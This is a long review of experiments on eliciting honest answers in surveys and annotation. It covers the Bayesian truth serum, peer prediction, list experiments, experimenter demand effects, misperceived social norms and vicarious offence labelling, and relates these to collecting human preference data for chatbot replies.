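The best-known application of the truth serum is a survey of psychologists. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices*, emailed 5,964 academics at US universities, and 2,155 responded. They asked whether respondents had ever engaged in ten practices that can make research misleading. The survey was anonymous, so instead of paying people they gave money to charity. They told one group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful the answers were, according to the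 truth serum, and told the other only that they would make a donation. Both groups also predicted how common each practice was. The percentages who admitted to five of the practices were:

| Practice | Control | Truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6 | 22.5 |
| Reporting an unexpected finding as if it had been predicted | 27.0 | 35.0 |
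| Excluding data after checking how this affects the results | 38.2 | 43.4 |
| Leaving out some of a study's conditions | 27.7 | 27.4 |
| Falsifying data | 0.6 | 1.7 |

Only the first two differences remained statistically significant after correcting for testing ten practices at once. John and colleagues interpret the higher figures as reflecting more honest answers. That is plausible, because psychologists have little reason to confess to things they haven't done, and admissions generally rose more for practices that respondents found harder to defend. However, this difference between practices was not statistically significant without the question about falsifying data.

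People's admissions also depend on what they count as a "yes". In a smaller survey, John and colleagues asked 133 people at a conference about 25 practices. Those who could only answer yes or no admitted to 3.8 on average, while those who could also answer "once or twice" or "occasionally" admitted to 6.0. Telling psychologists that honesty mattered could similarly have led them to count borderline cases, rather than to admit things they had wanted to hide. Some may also have guessed that researchers with a special method for getting at the truth were hoping for confessions. The truth serum would then have created a demand effect, with people giving the answers they thought the researchers expected.

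Lehmann also objects to a question that asked respondents what share of the psychologists who had engaged in each practice would admit it. He argues that John and colleagues evidently expected some people to lie, so the theory could not support what they told respondents about the scoring. He makes similar criticisms of a 2014 study by Loughran and colleagues, in which people scored with the truth serum reported being more willing to commit offences.

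### Workers who rate content

In 2011, Shaw, Horton and Chen tested several kinds of incentive on online workers who were assessing content, a task closer to annotation. Lehmann reports that workers under the truth serum were more accurate than workers whose pay depended directly on their accuracy. Their accuracy was still low, peaking at about 40% on two of the more subjective tasks, where guessing would have got 20% right.

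Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015), in *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, concluded that requesters should screen and train workers rather than rely on truth-serum payments. They collected 68,000 ratings and found that workers did better after a reading test and training in the specific task, but this first experiment had no truth-serum group. In the second, all the workers had passed the test and training before they rated the credibility of tweets. One group earned a bonus for matching the majority, another had the truth serum, and a third earned a bonus if other workers found their ratings the most plausible. A fourth group chose the best of the third group's ratings.

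The truth-serum group agreed with the crowd's most common answer least often, and the group that earned a bonus for matching the majority agreed with it most often. This measure favours the majority-bonus group, since it counts exactly what the bonus rewards. When Mitra and colleagues instead compared the ratings with three librarians' ratings, they found no significant difference between the groups.

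Mitra and colleagues also point out that their workers were far more accurate than those in the 2011 study. But even their workers who got no screening, training or bonus were right 55% to 80% of the time on the harder tasks, so most of the gap must have other causes, such as different tasks or better workers. Their experiments show that screening and training help, but not that they work better than the truth serum, because no experiment compared the two directly.

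Training also has a different effect when the question is about taste. If a company teaches workers to recognise credible tweets, their ratings may become more accurate, but annotators who are taught which replies are good will learn to report the company's preferences instead of their own.

### When people can see what pays

Researchers who test peer prediction have more often let people see the payments. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, using a multiplayer game with many rounds. In each round, players privately received one of two signals and reported one of the two. The researchers showed them what each combination of reports would pay. According to Lehmann, players soon coordinated on dishonest reports that paid more than honesty, as the theory of uninformative equilibria allows. A control group that earned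 a fixed amount per round was more honest.

Lehmann notes that this game made collusion easy. It had only four possible outcomes, players had many rounds in which to learn, and honest reporting took no effort, so players who received a fixed payment could not save effort by misreporting. Annotators who work alone would find it harder to coordinate by trial and error, though they could still settle on an obvious answer.

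In a 2022 experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, participants had to say which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the "true" one. They could draw a marble from the true box as a clue if they first did an unpaid task. One group received a flat payment, another bet on which box was the true one, and a third bet on how other participants would answer. The researchers explained the payments in full and never told anyone that honesty was best. People who bet on others' answers did the task more often than those who received a flat payment, but less often than those who bet on the box. This is good evidence that payments based on other people's answers can make people work harder, at least when the question has a correct answer and each clue is independent.

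In two further studies, one with students grading each other's work and one with online workers, researchers explained the basic features of a related rule, the peer truth serum. Lehmann reports small but significant improvements in both, though it is unclear whether participants understood the rule.

### Lehmann's verdict, and later uses

Lehmann judges the evidence for all these payment rules to be sparse and generally weak, and does not yet recommend them for science, policy or business. He thinks the promise of a reward for honesty has a small but reliable effect. He also criticises experiments that pay a fixed bonus only to top scorers, as Weaver and Prelec's first experiment and Schoenegger and Verheyen's experiment did. Someone who has to finish in the top third may do better with a risky answer that occasionally scores very high than with the honest answer, which scores best on average.

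Researchers still use the truth serum as if this question were settled. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) promised online participants a $5 "honesty bonus" if their truth-serum scores were in the top 10%, and cited the experiments with foils and the survey of psychologists as evidence that the method works. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the score to train a language model not to tell users what they want to hear. Its results can't settle whether such payments make people more honest, because the scores reward a model's answers.

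## Experiments: changing what respondents think others want

Most questionnaires don't pay respondents to match or predict other people's answers, but respondents may still adjust their answers toward what they think someone wants to hear. To measure this, researchers keep the question the same and change either who can see the answer or what respondents believe that audience wants.

### Answering in private

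People who shade their answers to make a good impression create what survey researchers call social desirability bias. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, prefer the broader term "sensitivity bias", because some respondents fear the police or an employer more than embarrassment. They argue that the bias arises only if respondents:

- have some audience in mind, which may be themselves;
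- think that this audience can at least roughly work out their answer;
- think that it prefers a particular answer;
- expect a different answer to cost them or others something.

An annotator who picks the polite reply to avoid looking unkind to a supervisor meets all four conditions. Someone who picks it because they think users will like it may expect no penalty for choosing otherwise, and would probably pick it in private too. Experiments that vary privacy can therefore detect answers people give out of fear or embarrassment, but will mostly miss guesses people make to be helpful.

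The simplest way to give respondents privacy is to let them fill in the questionnaire themselves. A randomised experiment varied five features of a survey on sexual behaviour and drug use, and self-completion had the most consistent effect. People who completed the questionnaire themselves reported more sexual partners, more sexually transmitted diseases and more condom use than people who answered an interviewer. None of the five features affected reports of lifetime drug use.

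The result for condoms complicates the usual interpretation that people admit more bad behaviour in private. People reported less condom use to an interviewer, but someone who wanted to look responsible should have reported more. Perhaps people found it embarrassing to discuss sex at all. Self-completion may also change how quickly people answer and how carefully they read, so the audience may not be the only difference.

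Tourangeau and Yan (2007), in *Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, reviewed this research and concluded that misreporting on sensitive topics is common and depends largely on the situation, including how the survey is designed and whether the respondent has anything embarrassing to report. Blair and colleagues cite the review's finding that 30% to 70% of people with clinically confirmed drug use under-report it.

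Privacy can also affect whether people answer at all. Nanes and Haim, in *Self-Administered Field Surveys on Sensitive Topics*, report that people were substantially more willing to answer sensitive questions when they could enter their answers on a tablet instead of telling an interviewer. Their examples include "Do you support the Taliban?" But people who agree to answer can still misreport, so greater willingness doesn't prove that the answers are more honest.

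Even a clear error in a survey may have nothing to do with what respondents think others want. In the first US National Election Study, in 1952, 74% of respondents said they had voted, but official turnout was 63%. Blair and colleagues point out that some respondents may have wanted to look like good citizens, others may have remembered voting in an earlier election, and the survey may have overrepresented voters.

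### The list experiment

A list experiment hides each person's answer even from the interviewer. Blair and colleagues illustrate the method with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the country's 2007 election. Interviewers read one randomly chosen group four statements about the campaign, such as "You met a politician personally to discuss his or her candidacy." They asked people how many of the statements applied to them, but not which ones. A second group heard the same four statements and a fifth, that they had received money from a party or politician. For a third group, the fifth statement was that they had voted for a party or politician because of such money. The number of people who gave each answer was:

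| What people heard | "One" | "Two" | "Three" | "Four" | "Five" | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four statements only | 290 | 235 | 72 | 25 | – | 1.73 |
| "Received money" added | 235 | 280 | 96 | 30 | 12 | 1.93 |
| "Voted because of money" added | 215 | 204 | 113 | 29 | 8 | 1.96 |

The lists were assigned at random, so the groups should have roughly the same average for the first four statements. The second group's average is 0.20 higher, and that difference must come from the fifth statement. Each person can add at most one for it, so about 20% of people counted it. By the same calculation, about 23% voted for someone because of money.

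The true second figure can't be higher than the first, since people have to receive money before it can influence their vote. But each estimate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so chance easily explains the contradiction. When interviewers asked directly, the share of people who said they had received money was about the same as the list estimate, but clearly fewer said it had influenced their vote. Kenyans were apparently willing to say that a politician had given them money, but not that the money had influenced their vote.

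A list does not protect everyone. By answering "five", the 12 people in the second group who gave that answer revealed to the interviewer that they had taken money. The method also needs very large samples, because only some respondents hear the sensitive statement and the other statements add noise. Blair and colleagues calculate that a typical list experiment would need 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question to 2,000. According to the *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a direct question to 1,000 people has to be wrong by more than 5.6 percentage points before a list experiment is likely to come closer to the truth.

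### How much lists change the estimates

Blair and colleagues collected 264 list experiments on questions where researchers expected people to misreport, and compared each result with the answers to a direct question. A positive number in this table means that more people said yes to the direct question than the list suggested:

| Topic | Expected error in direct answers | Average difference, in points | 95% interval | Experiments |
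|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian regimes | Too many say yes | +14 | 7 to 21 | 21 |
| Authoritarian regimes | Too few say yes | −8 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
| Selling one's vote | Too few say yes | −8 | −13 to −4 | 19 |
| Voting in an election | Too many say yes | +7 | −1 to 14 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Too few say yes | +4 | −2 to 9 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Too few say yes | −1 | −7 to 4 | 12 |

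Differences are largest on questions about authoritarian regimes, where respondents may fear prison as well as disapproval. On prejudice, Blair and colleagues were surprised to find almost no difference. They suggest that people either hold the views they report or don't trust the list to protect them. List experiments are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate bias.

Other reviews find that lists generally raise admissions. Li and Van den Noortgate (2022), in *A Meta-analysis of the Relative Effectiveness of the Item Count Technique*, combined 246 results and found that people were 8.9 percentage points more likely to select a sensitive item on a list than to admit to it directly. Ehler, Wolter and Junkermann (2021), in *Sensitive Questions in Surveys: A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis*, analysed 303 estimates and also found an improvement on average, but the results varied so much that they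 were unsure whether the method would work in any given future study.

They use "improvement" to mean that more people admitted to bad things or fewer claimed good ones. All the studies they analysed rest on the assumption that such a change makes the answers more accurate. In an earlier presentation, *Meta-Analysis of Experimental Studies on the Performance of the Item Count Technique*, Junkermann, Wolter and Ehler (2019) noted that researchers very rarely check these methods against known true values.

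The assumption is risky because careless respondents can produce the same pattern. Suppose some people pick a random number instead of counting. With four statements they choose from 0 to 4 and average 2, and with five they choose from 0 to 5 and average 2.5. The calculation treats the extra 0.5 as half of them admitting to the fifth statement. If 10% of a sample answers this way, a list experiment will estimate that 5% of people have done something even if nobody has. An error of that size could account for much of the average difference in some of these reviews, even if no one had hidden anything from the interviewer.

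### Telling people what the researcher hopes to find

Researchers can also keep the same audience but change what respondents think it wants. The psychologist Martin Orne argued in 1962 that demand effects arise because people in experiments look for clues to the study's purpose and act on them.

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, give a hypothetical example using the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to another. Suppose that someone would naturally give $4 out of $10. In one version of the game the recipient knows about the decision, and this person guesses that the researcher hopes for generosity and gives $5. In another version the recipient doesn't know, and the person guesses that the researcher hopes for selfishness and gives nothing. The researcher would conclude that the recipient's knowledge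 is worth $5, when in fact it made no difference to what the person wanted to do.

De Quidt and colleagues measured how large such effects can be by deliberately telling participants what the researchers expected or wanted them to do. They ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks, including the dictator game, investment decisions and repeatedly pressing two keys. In the weak hint, the researchers said they expected people who saw these instructions to do more, or less, than they normally would. In the strong hint, they said "You will do us a favor" by doing more, or less. If ordinary clues in a study are no more powerful than these hints, what people would naturally do must lie between the results for "more" and "less".

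In the dictator game, according to the *Online Appendix* to an earlier version, people gave these shares of the money on average:

| Hint | Asked for less | Asked for more |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 32% | 38% |
| Strong | 25% | 43% |

Across all the tasks, the gap between answers after "more" and "less" hints averaged 0.13 standard deviations for weak hints and 0.6 for strong ones. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.13 would move someone from the middle to about the 55th percentile, and 0.6 to about the 73rd. Each gap compares two opposite hints, so the effect of a single hint is smaller. For most tasks, the effect of weak hints wasn't statistically significant.

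De Quidt and colleagues consider their weak hint more revealing than the clues in a typical study, and conclude that ordinary demand effects are probably modest. They can't test this directly, because nobody observes what people would do without any clues. As a check, they looked at five earlier dictator-game experiments that varied people's anonymity or whether a white foreigner was present. People gave about 21% less, on average, when they were more anonymous or the foreigner was absent. By comparison, giving differed by 17% between the two weak hints and by 42% between the two strong hints.

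People were no less responsive to hints when their choices involved real money than when the choices were hypothetical. In the key-pressing task, though, strong hints had about 3.5 times as much effect on people who earned nothing for pressing as on people who earned 1 cent per 100 points. De Quidt and colleagues estimate that participants valued pleasing the researcher about as much as an extra 0.2 cents per 100 points. That is a weak motive, but it could still affect answers in a survey where respondents have no other reason to choose one answer over another.

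### Why other survey experiments found little movement

In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five political science experiments on topics including hiring, news choice and welfare, with more than 12,000 participants in total. They report that telling randomly chosen participants what the researchers expected to find didn't change the results. Even paying people to answer in line with those expectations did not consistently produce a demand effect.

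These findings conflict less than they seem to. Mummolo and Peterson's hints resembled de Quidt and colleagues' weak ones, which also had small effects. The two teams also measured different things. De Quidt and colleagues mostly looked at how much people gave, invested or worked, and told them directly to do more or less, whereas Mummolo and Peterson looked at differences between groups who saw different versions of a question.

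Mummolo and Peterson told some participants that the researchers expected job applicants with white-sounding names to get more interviews. A participant who wanted to help had to notice the name on the CV and work out whether to rate that applicant higher or lower. Rating every applicant more generously would not have changed the difference between the names. Mummolo and Peterson conclude that people have a limited ability to adjust their answers to researchers' expectations, which fits the disappointing results from paying them to do so.

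Another possibility is that participants were not reading carefully. The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) attributes this explanation to Sood, who had written about the poor quality of online survey data. De Quidt and colleagues' results give it some support. In a sample chosen to represent the US population, about 65% of people failed an attention check, and those who passed responded more strongly to hints. But inattention can't explain everything, because this sample was about as responsive overall as Amazon's online workers, of whom only 10% failed.

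Many participants also didn't take in the hint, or didn't believe it. In the dictator game, even among those who got a strong hint to give more, only 65% said afterwards that the researchers wanted people to give a lot, compared with 54% of those who got a weak hint.

*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects. Researchers can often avoid revealing which result they hope for, but a company that writes guidelines for annotators usually can't, because the purpose of the guidelines is to tell annotators which replies it wants. An annotator who has just read that replies should be courteous is in much the same position as a participant who has received a strong hint about the result the researchers want.

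### Telling people what most others think

Respondents may care less about the researcher than about what most people think. Researchers can test this by telling some people the majority view and comparing their answers with those of people who weren't told. If the answers differ, the people who were told may have changed their minds, or they may have kept their views and become more careful about what they say.

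In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was the same length as a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer aloud. Participants gave that wrong answer about a third of the time, although people who did the task alone almost never made a mistake. When Asch let participants write their answers privately, far fewer went along with the group. Most of those who conformed aloud had probably seen the right answer but gave the wrong one to avoid standing out.

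Shortly before the 2016 US presidential election, the economists Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin made the same comparison for a political view. They asked people in strongly Republican states whether they would authorise a donation to an anti-immigration group. About 54% agreed when their choice was anonymous, but only 34% did when they thought a researcher might contact them about it. The gap disappeared among people who first read that Donald Trump was certain to win their state. The news did not increase anonymous donations, so it seems to have made people more willing to reveal a view they already held.

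If anonymous answers do change, it is more likely that respondents have changed their minds. An annotator who hears that most people prefer blunt replies might reread one and notice something useful in it. But the annotator might also take this as a hint about what the researcher wants. The researcher could check for this by asking again some weeks later, in a survey with no visible connection to the first.

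People asked the same question before and after may repeat their first answer to look consistent, or change it because they think they are supposed to. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) concluded from six experiments that researchers can largely dismiss these worries. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* objects that all six used convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers, who may not respond as other people do.

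News about what the majority wants can have large effects without changing anyone's own preferences. Blair and colleagues mention accounts of the fall of the Berlin Wall in which small protests in Leipzig showed East Germans how many others shared their dislike of the regime. If those accounts are right, people already disliked the regime and only needed to learn that they were not alone. Such news is especially powerful when people have misjudged one another's private views, a situation known as pluralistic ignorance.

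### How a small average can hide a large shift

An audience can strongly influence answers to sensitive questions. Blair and colleagues estimate that in half of the settings where researchers expect people to exaggerate their support for an authoritarian regime, the exaggeration is between 5 and 24 percentage points. On less sensitive questions, where little depends on the answer, a weak hint about what others want changes the average answer only slightly, though it is hard to tell from an average how much any one person's answer changed.

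If a behaviour is rare, few people have anything to hide. Suppose 5% of people have sold their vote and 60% of those deny it. A survey will find that 2% have sold their vote, which is only 3 points too low, even though most of the vote sellers lied.

In a further experiment, de Quidt and colleagues had the same people play the dictator game or make an investment decision twice, first without a hint and then with a strong one. About 65% moved in the direction of the hint, 30% did not move and 5% moved the other way. The results for people who received a hint to give more in the dictator game, from the same online appendix, show how these groups combine:

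| Change after the hint | People | Average change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Gave more | 180 | +0.77 |
| Gave the same | 79 | 0 |
| Gave less | 7 | −0.40 |
| Everyone | 266 | +0.51 |

Most of the increases were probably responses to the hint. Some people might have given a different amount the second time without one, but random changes should lower the amount about as often as raise it, and only seven people gave less.

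Weak hints might work in a similar way on fewer people. The average gap between the "more" and "less" hints is 0.13 standard deviations, or roughly 0.065 in each direction if both hints work equally well. Everyone might have moved by that small amount, or one person in twelve might have moved by 0.77 and the rest not at all. De Quidt and colleagues did not give weak hints to people whose earlier, unprompted choice they had recorded, so their results are consistent with both possibilities.

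People can also misreport their views in opposite directions. Some Democrats may hide a suspicion that electoral fraud decided a US presidential election, while some Republicans may claim to believe it did when they don't. These errors could cancel out in a national average. Blair and colleagues describe a 1994 survey in which direct questions seemed to understate racial prejudice by about 10 points on policy issues, but to overstate it by about 10 points on matters such as interracial dating.

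When people must choose between two options, even a slight influence from what they think others want can reverse an answer, mainly among people who have almost no preference. If 52 of 100 annotators prefer the blunt reply, but three of them choose the polite one because they think the company wants it, the polite reply wins by 51 to 49.

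## Surveys and annotation studies that ask for both answers

Some researchers ask respondents both for their own view and for a prediction of what other people will say. Changing the audience can show whether it affects people's answers, but not what they think others want. Social scientists who ask both questions have mostly used the answers to find out what groups get wrong about their own members' views. Annotation researchers have asked for predictions in the hope that those from a few people can replace answers from many.

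### Majorities that underestimate their size

Pluralistic ignorance can sustain itself because people who think others would disapprove of their view keep quiet about it, which makes the view look rare. In 1968, for example, most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other white people supported racial segregation.

In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) looked for pluralistic ignorance among young married men in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly decide whether their wives work. They recruited 500 men in Riyadh and brought them to a hotel in groups of about 30 from the same area. The average participant knew 15 of the other 29. The men answered anonymously on their phones, with every other chair turned around so nobody could see a neighbour's screen.

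In private, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. They also guessed how many others in the room had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. About three-quarters guessed too low. Bursztyn and colleagues report an average error of 6.7 percentage points among supporters and 11 among opponents. The false consensus effect would lead opponents to give lower estimates, but it can't explain why supporters also guessed too low.

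In a national online survey of about 1,500 married men, 82% said they supported women's work, and 92% of respondents underestimated that figure. Some men might have claimed support because it sounded modern, so the researchers gave half of the sample a list experiment, which put support at 80%. They also checked whether men thought other respondents would misreport their views. Men's guesses about others' true opinions were almost the same as their guesses about others' answers.

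The share of people who guess too low is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who knew nothing and picked a number between 0 and 100 at random would guess below 82 about 82% of the time. Better evidence that the men's beliefs mattered comes from what happened when the researchers corrected them. They showed a random half of the men in Riyadh how their group had really answered, then offered everyone a choice between a $5 gift card and signing their wife up for a job-matching service. In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It first told some of the women about the 82% figure. These are the percentages with and without the correction:

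| Outcome | Not corrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Husband signed his wife up | 23 | 32 |
| The same, among men who had guessed too low | 21 | 33 |
| Wife applied for a job outside the home within three to five months | 6 | 16 |
| Wife had an interview for such a job | 1 | 6 |
| Female job-seeker chose the work outside the home | 18 | 33 |
| Female job-seeker turned up for it | 15 | 26 |

Among men who hadn't guessed too low, the correction made no difference. The researchers did not find a significant increase in the number of wives who had jobs outside the home. They also relied on husbands' reports for the later outcomes, and men who had seen the correction might have guessed what the callers hoped to hear. The data on women's attendance are less vulnerable to this problem because they come from the company's records.

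Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask the men for their own views again after the correction, so they can't rule out that some men changed their minds. But the effect was just as large among men who had supported women working from the start, and so had no need to change their minds.

A person can also think that women should be *allowed* to work outside the home without wanting his own wife to do so. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a seminar abstract, describes a survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh. It reports largely the same underestimation on the original questions but markedly different patterns on three questions about how women's work affects the family. A majority can therefore misjudge how common its view is on one question but not on a closely related one.

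The largest survey of this kind, reported in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva, Chopra and Falk, 2024), covered almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. Of these, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. On average, people thought only 43% of others in their country would. Random guesses would average about 50%, so guessing alone doesn't explain such a low figure.

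But nobody in the climate survey had to pay anything. In Weaver and Prelec's donation experiment, the share who voted to donate was about 40% lower when the vote was binding. If people in the climate survey overstated their generosity to a similar extent, 43% could be a fair estimate of how many people would really give, even if it is a poor estimate of how many say they would. The four economists did not correct anyone's beliefs in this survey, but in an earlier experiment in the United States they found that telling people how many others supported climate action made them more willing to act.

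### When predictions do better than people's own answers

The Saudi men misjudged other people's views, but in elections, people's guesses about others can predict the winner better than their own voting plans. Pollsters usually ask people whom they intend to vote for. *Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2011) compared this with asking who they think will win, regardless of their own vote, using state-level results from US presidential elections since 1952. The two questions pointed to different winners in 77 races, and the expectation question was right in 60 of them.

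Rothschild and Wolfers explain this by noting that a voting intention gives the pollster information about one person, while an expectation also draws on what that person has heard from friends, family and the news. They estimate that people answer the expectation question as if they had polled about 20 friends. If 100 respondents each reported only their own vote in a close race, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points. If each could also accurately report on 20 different friends, the poll would in effect cover more than 2,000 people, and the standard error would be about 1 point. The real gain is smaller, since respondents share some friends and friends tend to think alike. The method can also produce good forecasts from very unrepresentative samples, because people can predict that their own candidate will lose.

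Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, asked respondents what share of their social contacts would vote for each candidate. Adding these answers improved predictions of the 2016 US and 2017 French presidential elections. The answers also helped explain why some people changed their own vote at the last minute. People's expectations about others are therefore not always separate from their own preferences, because what their friends intend to do can change what they want.

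People probably predict elections better than they predict others' opinions on women's work because they hear more about other people's votes. Bursztyn and colleagues found some support for this in another national survey. Many men said they rarely or very rarely discussed with male friends and relatives whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Misperceptions of others' views were small among men who often discussed it and very large among men who rarely did. Annotators should likewise guess better what users like if they have seen how users react to real replies. Annotators who have seen only other annotators' choices may learn to predict those choices instead.

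### Paying people to match because the match is the point

Some researchers want to measure the expectation itself. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber (2013) wanted to measure what a group jointly regards as proper behaviour. Participants rated how socially appropriate various actions were and, like Huffman and colleagues' matching group, earned money if they gave the most common rating in their session.

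Krupka and Weber use agreement pay, which gives participants the same incentives as Keynes's newspaper contest. Their method relies on a shared norm that stands out as the obvious answer. Participants who personally see nothing wrong with keeping all the money should still rate it as inappropriate if they expect everyone else to. Krupka and Weber then compared the ratings with how other people behaved in versions of the dictator game. The ratings helped predict how giving would change between versions with the same possible final amounts, so they captured something that affects behaviour.

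For the same reason, the method can't show what people privately think. If Krupka and Weber had paid the men in Riyadh for matching one another on whether it is appropriate for a wife to work outside the home, the result could have accurately measured the norm the men perceived without showing that most of them disagreed with it.

### Labelling faces for oneself or for a crowd

In annotation projects, a company that wants to know how a large group would label an ambiguous item can collect many people's own answers or ask fewer people to predict what the group would say. In *Efficient Elicitation Approaches to Estimate Collective Crowd Answers*, Chung, Song and colleagues (2019) tested whether asking for predictions saves work.

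They chose the 40 most ambiguous photographs from a collection of facial expressions and asked 1,960 online workers in the United States to rate the emotion in them on a five-point scale from negative to positive. Each worker labelled five faces using one of eight methods:

| Format | Answering for oneself | Answering for others |
|---|---|---|
| One label | The best label | The label most workers would choose |
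| Several labels | Every label that could fit | Every label that some workers would choose |
| Ranking | Those labels, most plausible first | Those labels, most popular first |
| 100 tokens | Divided according to how likely each label seems | Divided according to how many workers would choose it |

Workers who answered for others had to imagine that 100 crowd workers had each chosen one value for the face. The researchers compared all the answers with those of a separate group, 50 people per face, who had each given one label of their own. They measured how far the estimated shares would have to move along the scale to match that group's shares.

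When only one worker's answer was available, asking for every label that others would choose worked best. Six of these answers did better than ten ordinary single labels and took 21.4% less working time. When workers gave every label that they themselves thought could fit, it took eight answers to beat the same ten single labels, and saved only 3.2% of the time. Ranking labels and dividing tokens took longer without giving better results. Workers who divided tokens put too many on a few labels, whether they were answering for themselves or for others.

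Most of the benefit seems to have come from letting people give several labels. Chung and colleagues found no significant difference between asking people for their own answers and asking how others would answer, either when both methods used the same total working time as four ordinary labels or when each face had ten or more answers. They still advise companies to ask workers how others would answer, which is a stronger recommendation than these comparisons support.

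In the experiment's single-label results, predictions of the most common label came about as close to the comparison group's answers as people's own labels did, even with 30 answers per face. This is odd, and it matters for preference data, because perfect predictions would hide minority answers. If 60% of people call a face neutral and 40% call it slightly negative, workers who predicted the most common label perfectly would all answer "neutral", however many workers the company asked. People's own answers would get closer to the true split as the sample grew. Workers must often have disagreed about which label was most common, and many may have assumed that others would see the face as they did.

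If so, a reader could not have told from the labels which instruction the workers received. Faces may be unusual, since an annotator's own reading of a face is a reasonable guide to how others will read it. Chung and colleagues expect their findings to apply when people disagree because the item is ambiguous, and less when they disagree because of personal bias. Someone with strong political views, for example, may find it hard to imagine how others would answer.

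### Judging offence on another group's behalf

Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, used vicarious annotation by asking people how offensive they found YouTube comments and how offensive people with other political affiliations would find them. The 2,310 comments came from the channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, and included 600 that mentioned abortion and 600 that mentioned guns. The final pool of annotators had 267 Democrats, 266 Republicans and 220 Independents. The researchers aimed for about 20 annotators per comment, with at least six from each group.

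They then compared the groups' majority verdicts using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two sets of verdicts are identical and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Republicans were both the worst at predicting other groups' verdicts and the hardest for others to predict. For instance, Republicans expected Independents to be offended by a comment saying Donald Trump belonged in prison, but Independents were not.

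A harder test is whether annotators did any better by predicting another group's verdict than they would have done by giving their own. The published figures for the 1,110 general comments make this comparison possible:

| Who predicted whom | Agreement if predictors had given their own verdict | Agreement of their prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats for Republicans | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Independents for Republicans | 0.39 | 0.35 |
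| Republicans for Democrats | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Independents for Democrats | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Democrats for Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Republicans for Independents | 0.39 | 0.37 |

People's predictions of another group's verdicts on comments were hardly more accurate than their own answers. The predictions were slightly closer to the group's real verdicts in three cases, slightly further away in two and no different in one, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. People changed some of their answers when asked about another group, but the changes were about as likely to be wrong as right.

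People often made the same mistakes as each other. Democrats' and Independents' predictions for Republicans agreed with each other (0.49) more than either agreed with what Republicans said (0.37 and 0.35). On abortion, Republicans and Independents largely agreed about what Democrats would find offensive (0.57), but their predictions matched Democrats' own judgments no better than chance (−0.05 and 0.00). A company that checked these annotators only against one another would conclude that they were reliable, and would need some Democrats' own answers to discover the error.

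For comments about guns, almost all the agreement figures (kappa) were close to zero, including those for people's own verdicts. Weerasooriya and colleagues interpret such results as deep disagreement on sensitive issues. But kappa can also be low because people rated carelessly or because nearly all the verdicts were the same, so these figures alone do not show that the groups saw the comments differently.

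### Do people agree more when they predict?

The theory of peer prediction leaves open a worrying possibility, that annotators could earn more by reporting what they think is popular, because they may agree about that more closely than about what they like. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, provide some evidence on this from the same YouTube comments. They measured how far individual members of each group agreed with one another, both when giving their own views and when predicting another group's. Their measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

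| Annotators | Own view | Predicting Democrats | Predicting Republicans | Predicting Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.176 | – | 0.172 | 0.143 |
| Republicans | 0.139 | 0.164 | – | 0.141 |
| Independents | 0.208 | 0.220 | 0.188 | – |

Agreement was low throughout, and predicting did not consistently raise it. Republicans agreed slightly more when they predicted other groups' views than when they gave their own. Pandita and colleagues write that the same is true of Democrats predicting Independents, but by this measure Democrats agreed less. So on this subject, annotators paid for agreement would have gained little by switching from their own views to predictions of this kind. That may not hold for chatbot replies, because visible features such as politeness or length can make the popular choice easier to guess. These annotators were also predicting people unlike themselves,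 while paying for agreement rewards people for predicting their colleagues.

Pandita and colleagues suggest that a company with a limited budget could use Independents in place of some Democrats and Republicans. Their figures offer some support. Independents who predicted for Democrats agreed with individual Democrats (0.183) about as well as Democrats agreed with one another (0.176), and the result for Republicans was similar. But Independents matched this level mainly because members of each party agreed so little among themselves. The researchers also warn that outsiders may miss coded insults that the targeted group would recognise.

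They say vicarious questions partly replicate the Bayesian truth serum because people speak more honestly about a topic when they answer indirectly. The resemblance is slight, because the truth serum's incentive comes from its scores, while these annotators received 10 cents per comment whatever they said.

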